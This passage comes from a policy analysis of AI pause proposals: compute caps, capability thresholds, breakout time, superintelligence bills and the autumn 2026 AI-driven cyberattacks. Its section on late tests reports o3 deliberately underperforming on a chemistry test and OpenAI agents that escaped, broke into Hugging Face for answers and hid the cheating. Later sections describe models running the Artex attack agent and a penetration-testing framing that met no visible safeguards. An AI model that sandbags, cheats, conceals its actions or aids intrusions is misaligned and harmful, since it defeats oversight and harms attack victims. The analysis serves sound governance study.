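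The main weakness of Ord's argument, which he acknowledges, is that most ways of using extra inference compute reach a plateau, after which more compute hardly helps, and researchers need time to find methods that get past it. He adds that they were finding such methods quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model was still improving when it used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

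Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in August 2026 for a MIRI fellowship. He combined published benchmark runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. He grouped the runs by the number of tokens the models wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

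In every half-year of releases he examined, Ruiloba Portilla found that scores rose with the number of tokens, but ever more slowly, and then levelled off. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically, in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the compute used, so each further gain of the same size requires a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models did better with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

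His estimate of the exchange rate between training and inference compute is too high. He writes that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. That figure is based on the number of tokens models needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The error grows with the gap in training compute. If the rate held over a thousandfold gap, a developer would need about 3,000 times the inference, not 16,000 times.

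Counting tokens also overstates how much inference compute is needed to substitute for training compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the usual recipe, which Ord describes, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters. The smaller model would then need only about 4.5 times as much compute to generate 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure. This correction weakens the case for a cap, but the plateau he found doesn't depend on it.

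He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the smaller one 5.5 × 10^23, so MIRI's cap would have banned the larger and allowed the smaller. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model handles customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that long answers help small models with easier tasks and large models with harder ones. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because each rate of gain comes from only two settings, low and high effort.

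He thinks this evidence weakens Ord's argument about deployment. If extra inference stops helping at some point, and training compute determines how well a model can perform by then, a cap still limits what a new model can do. However, his data cover only single attempts at each benchmark. They leave out the method of making many attempts and picking the best, which he names as a subject for further study. That method may keep helping for longer when a user can check answers automatically, as with a computer program that must pass a test.

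### Models that train their successors

Ord also argues that a developer can train a new model on long, compute-intensive answers from the previous one. The new model then learns to give equally good answers with less compute. It may be no larger than the old model, and the developer can repeat the process.

This has worked in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with a network that suggested moves for a given position. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and so played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the combined system's choices, and repeated the process with the improved network. Within 72 hours the system beat an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. Progress levelled off after 40 days. By then the network without any search played about as well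 as a human professional, and with search it was far stronger than any human.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell good training data from bad. This is nearly as easy in mathematics and programming, since a computer can check a proof or run a program. A developer can generate many attempts and keep the ones that work. Essays and business advice have no such check. Ord suggests that a model could edit and grade its own drafts, but he doubts whether the whole process would carry over to language models. It might level off early, or need larger models at each step.

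A cap on training compute would do little to stop developers from training models on model-generated data. The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 10^22 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on those tokens takes another 3 × 10^22. One round would therefore use 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 4 percent of MIRI's cap and less than half of its limit on post-training. If the developer kept only one attempt in ten, generating the data would take 10^23 FLOP, and the round would exceed the post-training limit only if inspectors counted generation as part of training.

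The cost of generating data is also falling. Ruiloba Portilla calculated how much it cost to run the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with the cheapest model that reached a given score, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. This figure is sensitive to how the trends are combined. Weighting them by their statistical precision gave 32,000-fold, and removing one outlying trend gave 27-fold. *The Price of Progress* found a much lower rate for individual benchmarks, five- to tenfold a year. Even a fivefold fall each year makes the same data 25 times cheaper after two years.

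Ruiloba Portilla found another sign in the size of models. Relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, models shrink by about half every 15 months, and developers train them on correspondingly more data. Small models are cheap to run, which a developer would want both for producing training data and for serving customers. Public data cannot show which companies use their models to produce training data or how much they gain from it, so he leaves this argument open. It is the more serious of the two for a cap, because this use of models would produce new ones that are more capable even with short answers.

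### Keeping a cap effective

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett of MIRI gives two conditions for a training cap to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and any model a developer can train below the cap must remain harmless. Algorithmic progress threatens both conditions, because it brings dangerous models under the cap and lets smaller clusters train them. Developers may also learn to spread one large run over many small sites, which would defeat the monitoring even if the total compute stayed the same.

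One response is to count more kinds of compute toward the cap, as MIRI's limit on post-training and Aguirre's lifetime accounting already do. Ord considers a two-part rule that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and any model above 10^24 FLOP whose developer has trained it to benefit from long inference. He warns that such a rule is more complicated and draws a less clear line. It would also miss post-training techniques that improve a model without a large training run. By one set of estimates that Ho lists, a single technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would.

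Adding inference to the total would be harder still, because the amount depends on each user and each question. Ord observes that a threshold that included inference would have to regulate dangerous uses instead of dangerous models. Barnett replies that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and those would already be monitored under his plan. This monitoring would work against someone who wants thousands of long answers a day, but not against someone who needs only a handful.

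Another reply is to restrict the research that saves compute. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would target work that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to spread training over many sites. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track the researchers and interview them regularly. Counting chips would not help much, because the experiments can be small. The largest ones by Gundlach and colleagues used 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 17 minutes, and MIRI's draft requires approval only from 10^22 FLOP. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviews with human researchers would miss most of it.

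Tadepalli also recommends slowing efficiency gains, but for a different reason. In his model, AI research can accelerate without more chips or people only if each doubling of research effort makes AI at least twice as efficient. His central estimate is just above that threshold, so slowing efficiency growth by about 6 percent would prevent the acceleration. The same slowdown would hardly help a compute cap, because at the rate he uses, the compute needed for a given ability would still fall tenfold in 2.7 years instead of 2.5.

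The remaining option is to lower the cap as methods improve, which Barnett says governments must do if dangerous models become trainable below it. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, they would have to divide the cap by g every year. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years at g = 3, or after two years at g = 10. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could then reach the cap in about a week, so governments would also have to lower the limit on clusters and search for smaller groups of chips. Barnett accepts that governments could no longer control training through compute if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

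Existing law offers little precedent for lowering a compute limit over time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the AI Act contains no formula for updating its threshold, and cites a recommendation to raise it tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. The Act aims its duties at the most advanced models, and as training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models behind the frontier. A cap meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach has to come down instead.

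Governments would also have to know g. If they divided the cap by 3 each year while methods improved tenfold a year, after three years developers could train models that would have needed 37 times the original cap with the earlier methods. If they divided it by 10 each year while methods improved only threefold, they would ban models far weaker than the ones they had meant to stop. Published estimates of g run from 2.5 to 60, so governments could correct the schedule only by testing what the newest models under the cap can do.

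## Capability thresholds

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, however little compute it took to train. Better algorithms can't get around such a limit, but measuring an ability is much harder than counting operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an association of AI developers, defines a capability threshold as a specific ability at which a model would pose an unacceptable risk to society without countermeasures. The brief's example is a model that gives clear instructions for making a deadly, easily transmitted pathogen. Most developers' safety policies use thresholds of this kind. An ability is more closely tied to harm than an amount of compute is, and easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe.

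### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Drafters have to define a capability narrowly enough to test. "Help with biological weapons" is too vague, since a textbook gives some help. In the safety policy that Anthropic followed in 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Another, for AI research, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

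Nobody can test the first of these directly, because that would mean building a weapon. Testers use substitutes, such as exam questions, faulty laboratory procedures for the model to correct, and trials that compare people working with the model to people who have only the internet.

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score zero and still contain the knowledge, so testers prefer a version that doesn't refuse, and they give it tools and many attempts. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI went further and trained copies of the model to do as well as possible at biology and hacking, as a criminal with the weights might. Even those copies fell short of the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company published the weights.

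Because tests are imprecise, a careful rule sets a warning threshold some distance below the dangerous level. It also names who declares that a model has crossed the line and which activity must then stop. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the questions its members have yet to settle include how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as if it had crossed the company's weapons threshold, though it said it had not established that the model had. In one of its trials, people drew up plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent on the graders' scale, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic had ruled out a crossing for every earlier model, but said it could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore added filters against weapons-related requests and stronger protection for the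 weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and treated it as if it had, as a cautious threshold should require. Its policy required safeguards for such a model, and these were ready, so Opus 4 went on sale immediately. A pause with the same threshold would have halted Opus 4, even though the model may have been below it.

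### One ability or an overall score

A rule can also draw its line on a general index. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88 percent, and a model four units above it 98 percent. Strong models get nearly the same score on an easy benchmark, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones. Overlapping benchmarks let it compare models that were never tested on the same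 one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues object that nobody can test for a danger nobody has thought of. A general index partly answers this objection, because a model that gains broadly will score higher even if the testers never considered its most dangerous skill. A developer also cannot get below the threshold by removing a model's knowledge of one subject. An index therefore suits a pause meant to halt AI progress as a whole.

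The index is much less suited to a pause aimed at one particular danger. No value of the index corresponds to the ability to help with a pathogen. A limit on the index would stop a model that had improved mainly at law and translation, but would permit a specialised protein-design model that did badly at everything else. Developers can also inflate the number by training for the benchmarks. The index makes more sense as a signal that a model needs specific tests than as evidence that it is dangerous.

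### Why tests come late

A model can cross a capability threshold during training before anyone tests it, so some developers test partly trained versions. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. In its first safety framework, from the same year, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

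Those intervals are long. Suppose that Larch, the invented company, trains Larch 3 at a steady speed for 100 days until it reaches 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A test at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall on day 25, and the next one, after a fourfold increase in compute, on day 100. If the model became dangerous on day 26, Larch would train it for another 74 days before the next test. Stopping then would not remove the danger, because the weights would already exist, and a thief or a careless employee could release them.

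A partly trained model also performs worse than the finished product. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The alarm has to allow for this gain as well as for growth between tests. If a dangerous ability appeared at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and Larch allowed for fourfold growth between tests and a tenfold gain from post-training, its alarm would have to go off at one-fortieth of that compute, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Larch 2, which is already on sale, was trained with more than that. A margin wide enough to prevent a late discovery would therefore stop many models that turn out to be harmless.

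More frequent tests shorten the gap, but each one takes staff and computing time, and a rushed test may not reveal what the model can do. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores rise with the number of tokens, so a tester who allows only short answers may place a model below the threshold when longer answers would put it above.

Models may also perform differently because they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an example in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 model read in documents it came across that a model would not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test. In some runs it then gave wrong answers on purpose and wrote in its reasoning that this was its aim. This behaviour is the most serious problem for a capability threshold, because any such threshold penalises high scores. The researchers designed the situation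 to provoke the behaviour, so the result does not show how often models hold back in ordinary tests.

Anthropic found a related problem that month in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output often stated that it was probably being tested. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more in some experiments. This finding concerns conduct more than ability, but a regulator has to test conduct to learn whether a model would resist shutdown.

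Scores can also be too high. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide the cheating and exchanged messages acknowledging that it went against their instructions. A high score obtained with stolen answers would not have measured the intended ability, although the break-in itself was better evidence of hacking ability than any score.

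### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed using a training compute threshold as an "initial filter" to pick out the models a regulator should examine. Tests of those models would then determine which safety measures the developer must take.

They think tests could not serve as the filter, because a filter has to be easy to measure and available early, as compute estimates are. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a developer used without learning trade secrets. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute filter leaves small developers alone. But they consider compute too crude to determine what a developer must do, since some large models pose little danger and some small ones may pose a lot. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them if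 they prove unnecessary. In a pause, that would mean halting every run above the compute threshold until tests show which ones may continue.

The compute filter is the weak point, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below it. Heim and Koessler accept this and rely on other laws to address part of the problem. They also recommend counting only the compute used in the first, largest training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. But they wrote before the first reasoning models, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. A filter that followed their advice today would undercount the compute used for the models that gained most from post-training.

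American bills have adopted a similar division. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year to set up a testing programme for advanced AI under the Secretary of Energy. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a legislation-tracking site, the bill identifies advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Secretary could replace with another definition if Congress approved. The bill defines superintelligence separately, by abilities such as long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

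Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives a developer's current version of a capability threshold. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

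Outside testers remove a conflict of interest, since a developer that tests its own model loses money if the model fails. But they would face all the same problems of elicitation, and a model could do well on tests built for four known dangers while posing a fifth. The proposal's capability threshold also limits only release, not development, so a company whose model failed could keep training it and using it internally. Amodei acknowledges that stronger rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft. The essay came out a month before the OpenAI agents escaped, and Amodei has since called for pacing.

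### Breakout time

A harmless model can still make a dangerous one easy to build. One proposal from September 2026 therefore sets its threshold by breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having the material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond.

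The proposal calls for a margin of two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that the margin is meant to leave governments at least one year to act even if the estimate proves too long. AI is also a harder case than uranium in one respect. A better model helps researchers build the next one, so the last stage of progress may be the fastest, whereas enriching the first half of the material for a bomb does not speed up work on the second half.

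A simple calculation shows what breakout time depends on. Suppose that a dangerous model would take C = 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that better methods divide the requirement by g each year. A hidden team can perform R FLOP a year. If it waits t years for methods to improve and then trains, it needs

t + C / (R × g^t)

years in total. Waiting too long wastes time, and starting too early means a longer run. The table gives the shortest total for two sites of H100 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

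| Hidden site | No progress in methods | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 32 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

On these figures, a limit on chips leaves less breakout time when methods improve quickly. Permitting a stronger model also shortens that time if the team can use the model to improve its methods. The paper notes that a pause could allow a more capable model and keep the same breakout time if it allowed fewer chips.

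A capability threshold can move down as well as up. If somebody published a more efficient training method, the supervising body could order companies to delete the weights of their strongest permitted model and return to an older one. The author thinks that at the pace of September 2026, AI systems could take over AI research completely within one or two years, which is already less than the target. On that estimate, a pause would have to begin with deletions, and the author lists GPT-6 as a candidate. This rule is far stricter than a freeze at the current frontier, although both are capability thresholds. Deletions still could not lower the starting point below the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders.

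Breakout time is the right thing to consider for a pause that somebody may try to evade, but nobody can measure it for AI. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and physicists agreed on how much a bomb needed. An AI inspector would need a forecast of research that nobody has done yet, and a government whose companies stood to lose their best product would dispute that forecast.

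### Bans on superintelligence

Some proposals set the threshold much higher, at superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 open letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, together with strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes its central demand.

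The proposed ban is clear enough as a goal, and it has the unusual merit of stating the conditions under which it could be lifted. As a rule for a pause, however, it omits nearly everything discussed so far. It specifies no test for the limit and no margin below it, and it would let a company train ever stronger models up to that limit. A company that discovered it had exceeded the limit would already have done what the ban forbids. All the models now on sale could stay on sale unless someone decided that they were already over the limit.

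Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban both building and deploying superintelligence. Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

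Unlike the permanent ban, which depends on capability, the temporary pause depends on compute. It would cover work on "advanced" systems, which the bill's official section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and would not end until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had rules in place. Using compute avoids the timing problem during the pause, since nobody has to test a model to know that its training must stop. The problem would return afterwards, when companies could train advanced systems again under the department's rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

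The definition of superintelligence is looser than the one in the 2025 statement because it specifies "most domains or tasks" rather than essentially all of them. A regulator would have to choose the tasks and decide whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert. A model already on sale might qualify if the list were dominated by exam questions and short programming problems, but it would not if the list gave equal weight to running a business or raising a child. The other half of the definition is even harder to apply, since nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

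The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify a system's own functions. Casar presented the bill as banning systems that display these characteristics, but Stan reports that the summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. A ban would affect products now in use rather than only leading to closer attention.

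In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If Casar's reading is correct, this objection is hard to answer on deception. Sanders' announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents tried to conceal what they were doing. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that does not settle which existing ones it would ban.

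The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would affect existing models in several ways. The ban covers deployment, so a model already on sale would become illegal if the department found that it met the definition. After the pause, developers and sellers of advanced AI would also need a charter from the department. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing a capability would be an alternative to withdrawing the model, although retraining can suppress an ability without erasing it.

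The pause would stop Larch from training Larch 3. Larch 2, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, counts as advanced, but Larch could keep selling it during a pause on development. Retraining it to improve it might be forbidden, and Larch would need a charter to go on selling it once the pause ended. Larch Mini is below 10^25 FLOP and would be exempt from both the pause and the charter, unless it showed a banned characteristic. Cappelletti reports that the bill faces long odds in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

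### Testing models after release

A capability threshold can apply to a model already in use if someone retests it and a failure has consequences. Retesting matters because a released model can gain abilities from new tools and methods, and because testers learn to ask better questions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after deployment. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, so that a regulator examines the most widely used models. Nobody knows the number of users before release, so such a rule has to apply to products already on the market.

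Company policies have differed on when to retest a model and what to do if it crosses a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a new assessment when a system's conditions of use changed so much that the old one might no longer apply. Google DeepMind's first framework set retesting partly by time, after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy before 2026 was the most explicit about consequences. If a released model turned out to need safeguards that the company could not provide, even temporarily, Anthropic would replace it with a model below the threshold.

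Companies can drop these promises. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

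Amodei raises another problem with commitments made in advance. He writes that with a fixed list of safety requirements, a company may spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the largest risks. That is a good reason to revise the tests as evidence comes in, but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, which can stay in place while the tests change. The argument about competitors is more serious, though it supports a rule that binds all of them. Casar adds that no other industry may set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

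Amodei's June proposal would give the government the power to have releases "blocked or reversed" when a model does not meet high safety standards. It calls for tests and the prompt reporting of safety incidents, but it sets no schedule for retesting. An incident report could lead to a new test, but only after something had gone wrong.

If an open-weight model such as Larch Mini fails a retest after release, its developer can't stop people from running the copies they have already downloaded. The developer therefore has to find out the worst the model can do before publishing it, including what it could do if someone retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss.

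## Risks from models already released

Critics of a training pause object that it ignores the models people already use. They argue that criminals and careless users would still do harm with those models, and that programmers would still make them more capable with better tools, prompts, agent software and cheap fine-tuning. They also argue that rival developers would still train new models on the answers they get through an API.

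### The critics of the 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Within days, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that a pause "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models". The harms they meant were fairly ordinary. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour.

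Gebru, Bender and colleagues made a similar complaint that week in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models. In their view, the harm comes from companies that take data without permission, exploit workers, fill the internet with synthetic media and concentrate power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

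This is mainly an argument about priorities, since a government could pass such laws whether or not anyone paused training. Narayanan and Kapoor also made a technical forecast that bears more directly on what a pause should limit. They expected new capabilities and risks to come mostly from the thousands of apps and plug-ins that connect models to the world, because most gains in usefulness no longer came from making models larger. They also noted that a 4-gigabyte model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop, and concluded that nobody could contain such models.

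Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast was half right. Training runs kept growing after GPT-4 and produced far more capable models, so size still mattered a great deal. But much of the hacking in the autumn of 2026 came from software that connects ordinary models to attack tools, which is close to what they predicted.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the same two writers argued that society should strengthen its defences against misuse instead of trying to restrict access to capable models. Among other critics in 2026, Perez raised the legal question of who may stop a system already in operation. Ansari, a computer scientist, found that none of the European Union, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check whether developers were evading compute thresholds through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread over several sites.

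### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Computer crime provides the clearest evidence that people misuse models already in circulation. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software designed for penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. They ran it on cheap open models, or on commercial models accessed through illegal API resellers.

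The NCSC found that these agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, and cost little to run in large numbers. They also generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders can detect them easily, though the agency warned that future software might be stealthier.

The NCSC was most worried about Artex, a program that a Chinese security engineer had released on the code-sharing site GitHub in August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) explains that the user states a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further help. The agents can run on any language model. In some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

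The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with Artex and eventually removed it from GitHub, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to circulate. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Amazon's investigators found groups that used Artex to steal login keys for AI services, then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys.

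*Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, gives the number of breaches by unauthorised access that companies reported to Japan's privacy regulator. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the September figure.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
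| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of breach reports rose about fivefold between September and the first half of October, but that doesn't mean AI attacks rose fivefold. Companies may discover and report a breach long after it happened, and one attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total may be higher.

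Nippon.com's staff write that many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's figures don't separate those cases. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that investigators found Artex on servers used against Japanese companies and identified eight firms that had disclosed breaches. These findings are good evidence that Artex contributed to the surge, but they don't account for most of the 830 reports.

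State-backed hackers were using AI before Artex appeared. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write advanced malware.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Since at least October, attackers had used AI against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The bureau presented Artex as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. The warning's title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs the bureau to write that in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI announced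 no arrests with the warning.

### Whether an earlier cap would have prevented them

An attack of the kind the NCSC describes needs a badly secured target, a program such as Artex, and a model to run it. If the United States and China had agreed on a training cap in November 2025 and both enforced it, the cap would have affected only the model.

The FBI examined Artex installations that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models, with DeepSeek's Flash family by far the most common. Attackers liked the Flash models' balance of ability and cost, and the models showed no visible safeguards when attackers described their work as penetration testing. V4-Flash, a recent member of the family, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical paper.

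By the usual formula, a model of V4-Flash's shape reaches 10^24 FLOP after training on about 13 trillion tokens and 10^25 after about 128 trillion. Large open models of recent years have typically trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens; Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, used 36 trillion. If V4-Flash is typical, its training took between 1.2 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. In that case, MIRI's cap would have banned it, but a cap of 10^25 or 10^27 would have allowed it.

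A cap of 10^25 FLOP would also have left DeepSeek free to improve its cheap models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a successor that uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token. In DeepSeek's own tests, before post-training, it performed as well as the much larger V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion.

Even MIRI's stricter cap would have left attackers with every model released before it, and some of those could already do serious damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations that September, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work. Because Claude was a closed model, Anthropic could detect the group and ban its accounts. The open models of that time were weaker, and a strict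 cap might have kept them that way.

Good security practice would have done far more than any cap. The NCSC concluded that such practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. None of the weaknesses were new, and typical attackers already had the kinds of hacking tools the agents used. An agent might find in minutes a forgotten access key that would once have gone unnoticed for years, but the company could have removed the key at any time.

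The models may still have made a difference. Companies had left the same weaknesses open for years, yet the rise began in September, so something else must have changed. The most likely cause is the software, since Artex had appeared a month earlier, but cheaper and better models probably helped. Testing Artex with models from 2025 would give some idea of how much they helped.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP or higher would therefore have prevented few of these attacks, if any. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would probably have kept attackers from getting their favourite model and might have prevented some attacks, but only if China had enforced it, because an American cap alone would not have bound DeepSeek. Misuse does continue after training stops, and it can also grow quickly when someone publishes a new program, as it did in the autumn of 2026.

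### How much a finished model can improve

Artex also illustrates the claim that existing models gain ability after training. Researchers compare such gains with those from larger training runs using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement.

Suppose that a model trained with C₀ FLOP scores 50 on a test, and that a new tool raises its score to 57. The researchers estimate how much training compute, C₁, a model without the tool would need to score 57. The compute-equivalent gain is

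C₁ / C₀

If scores on this test rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the extra 7 points are equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute.

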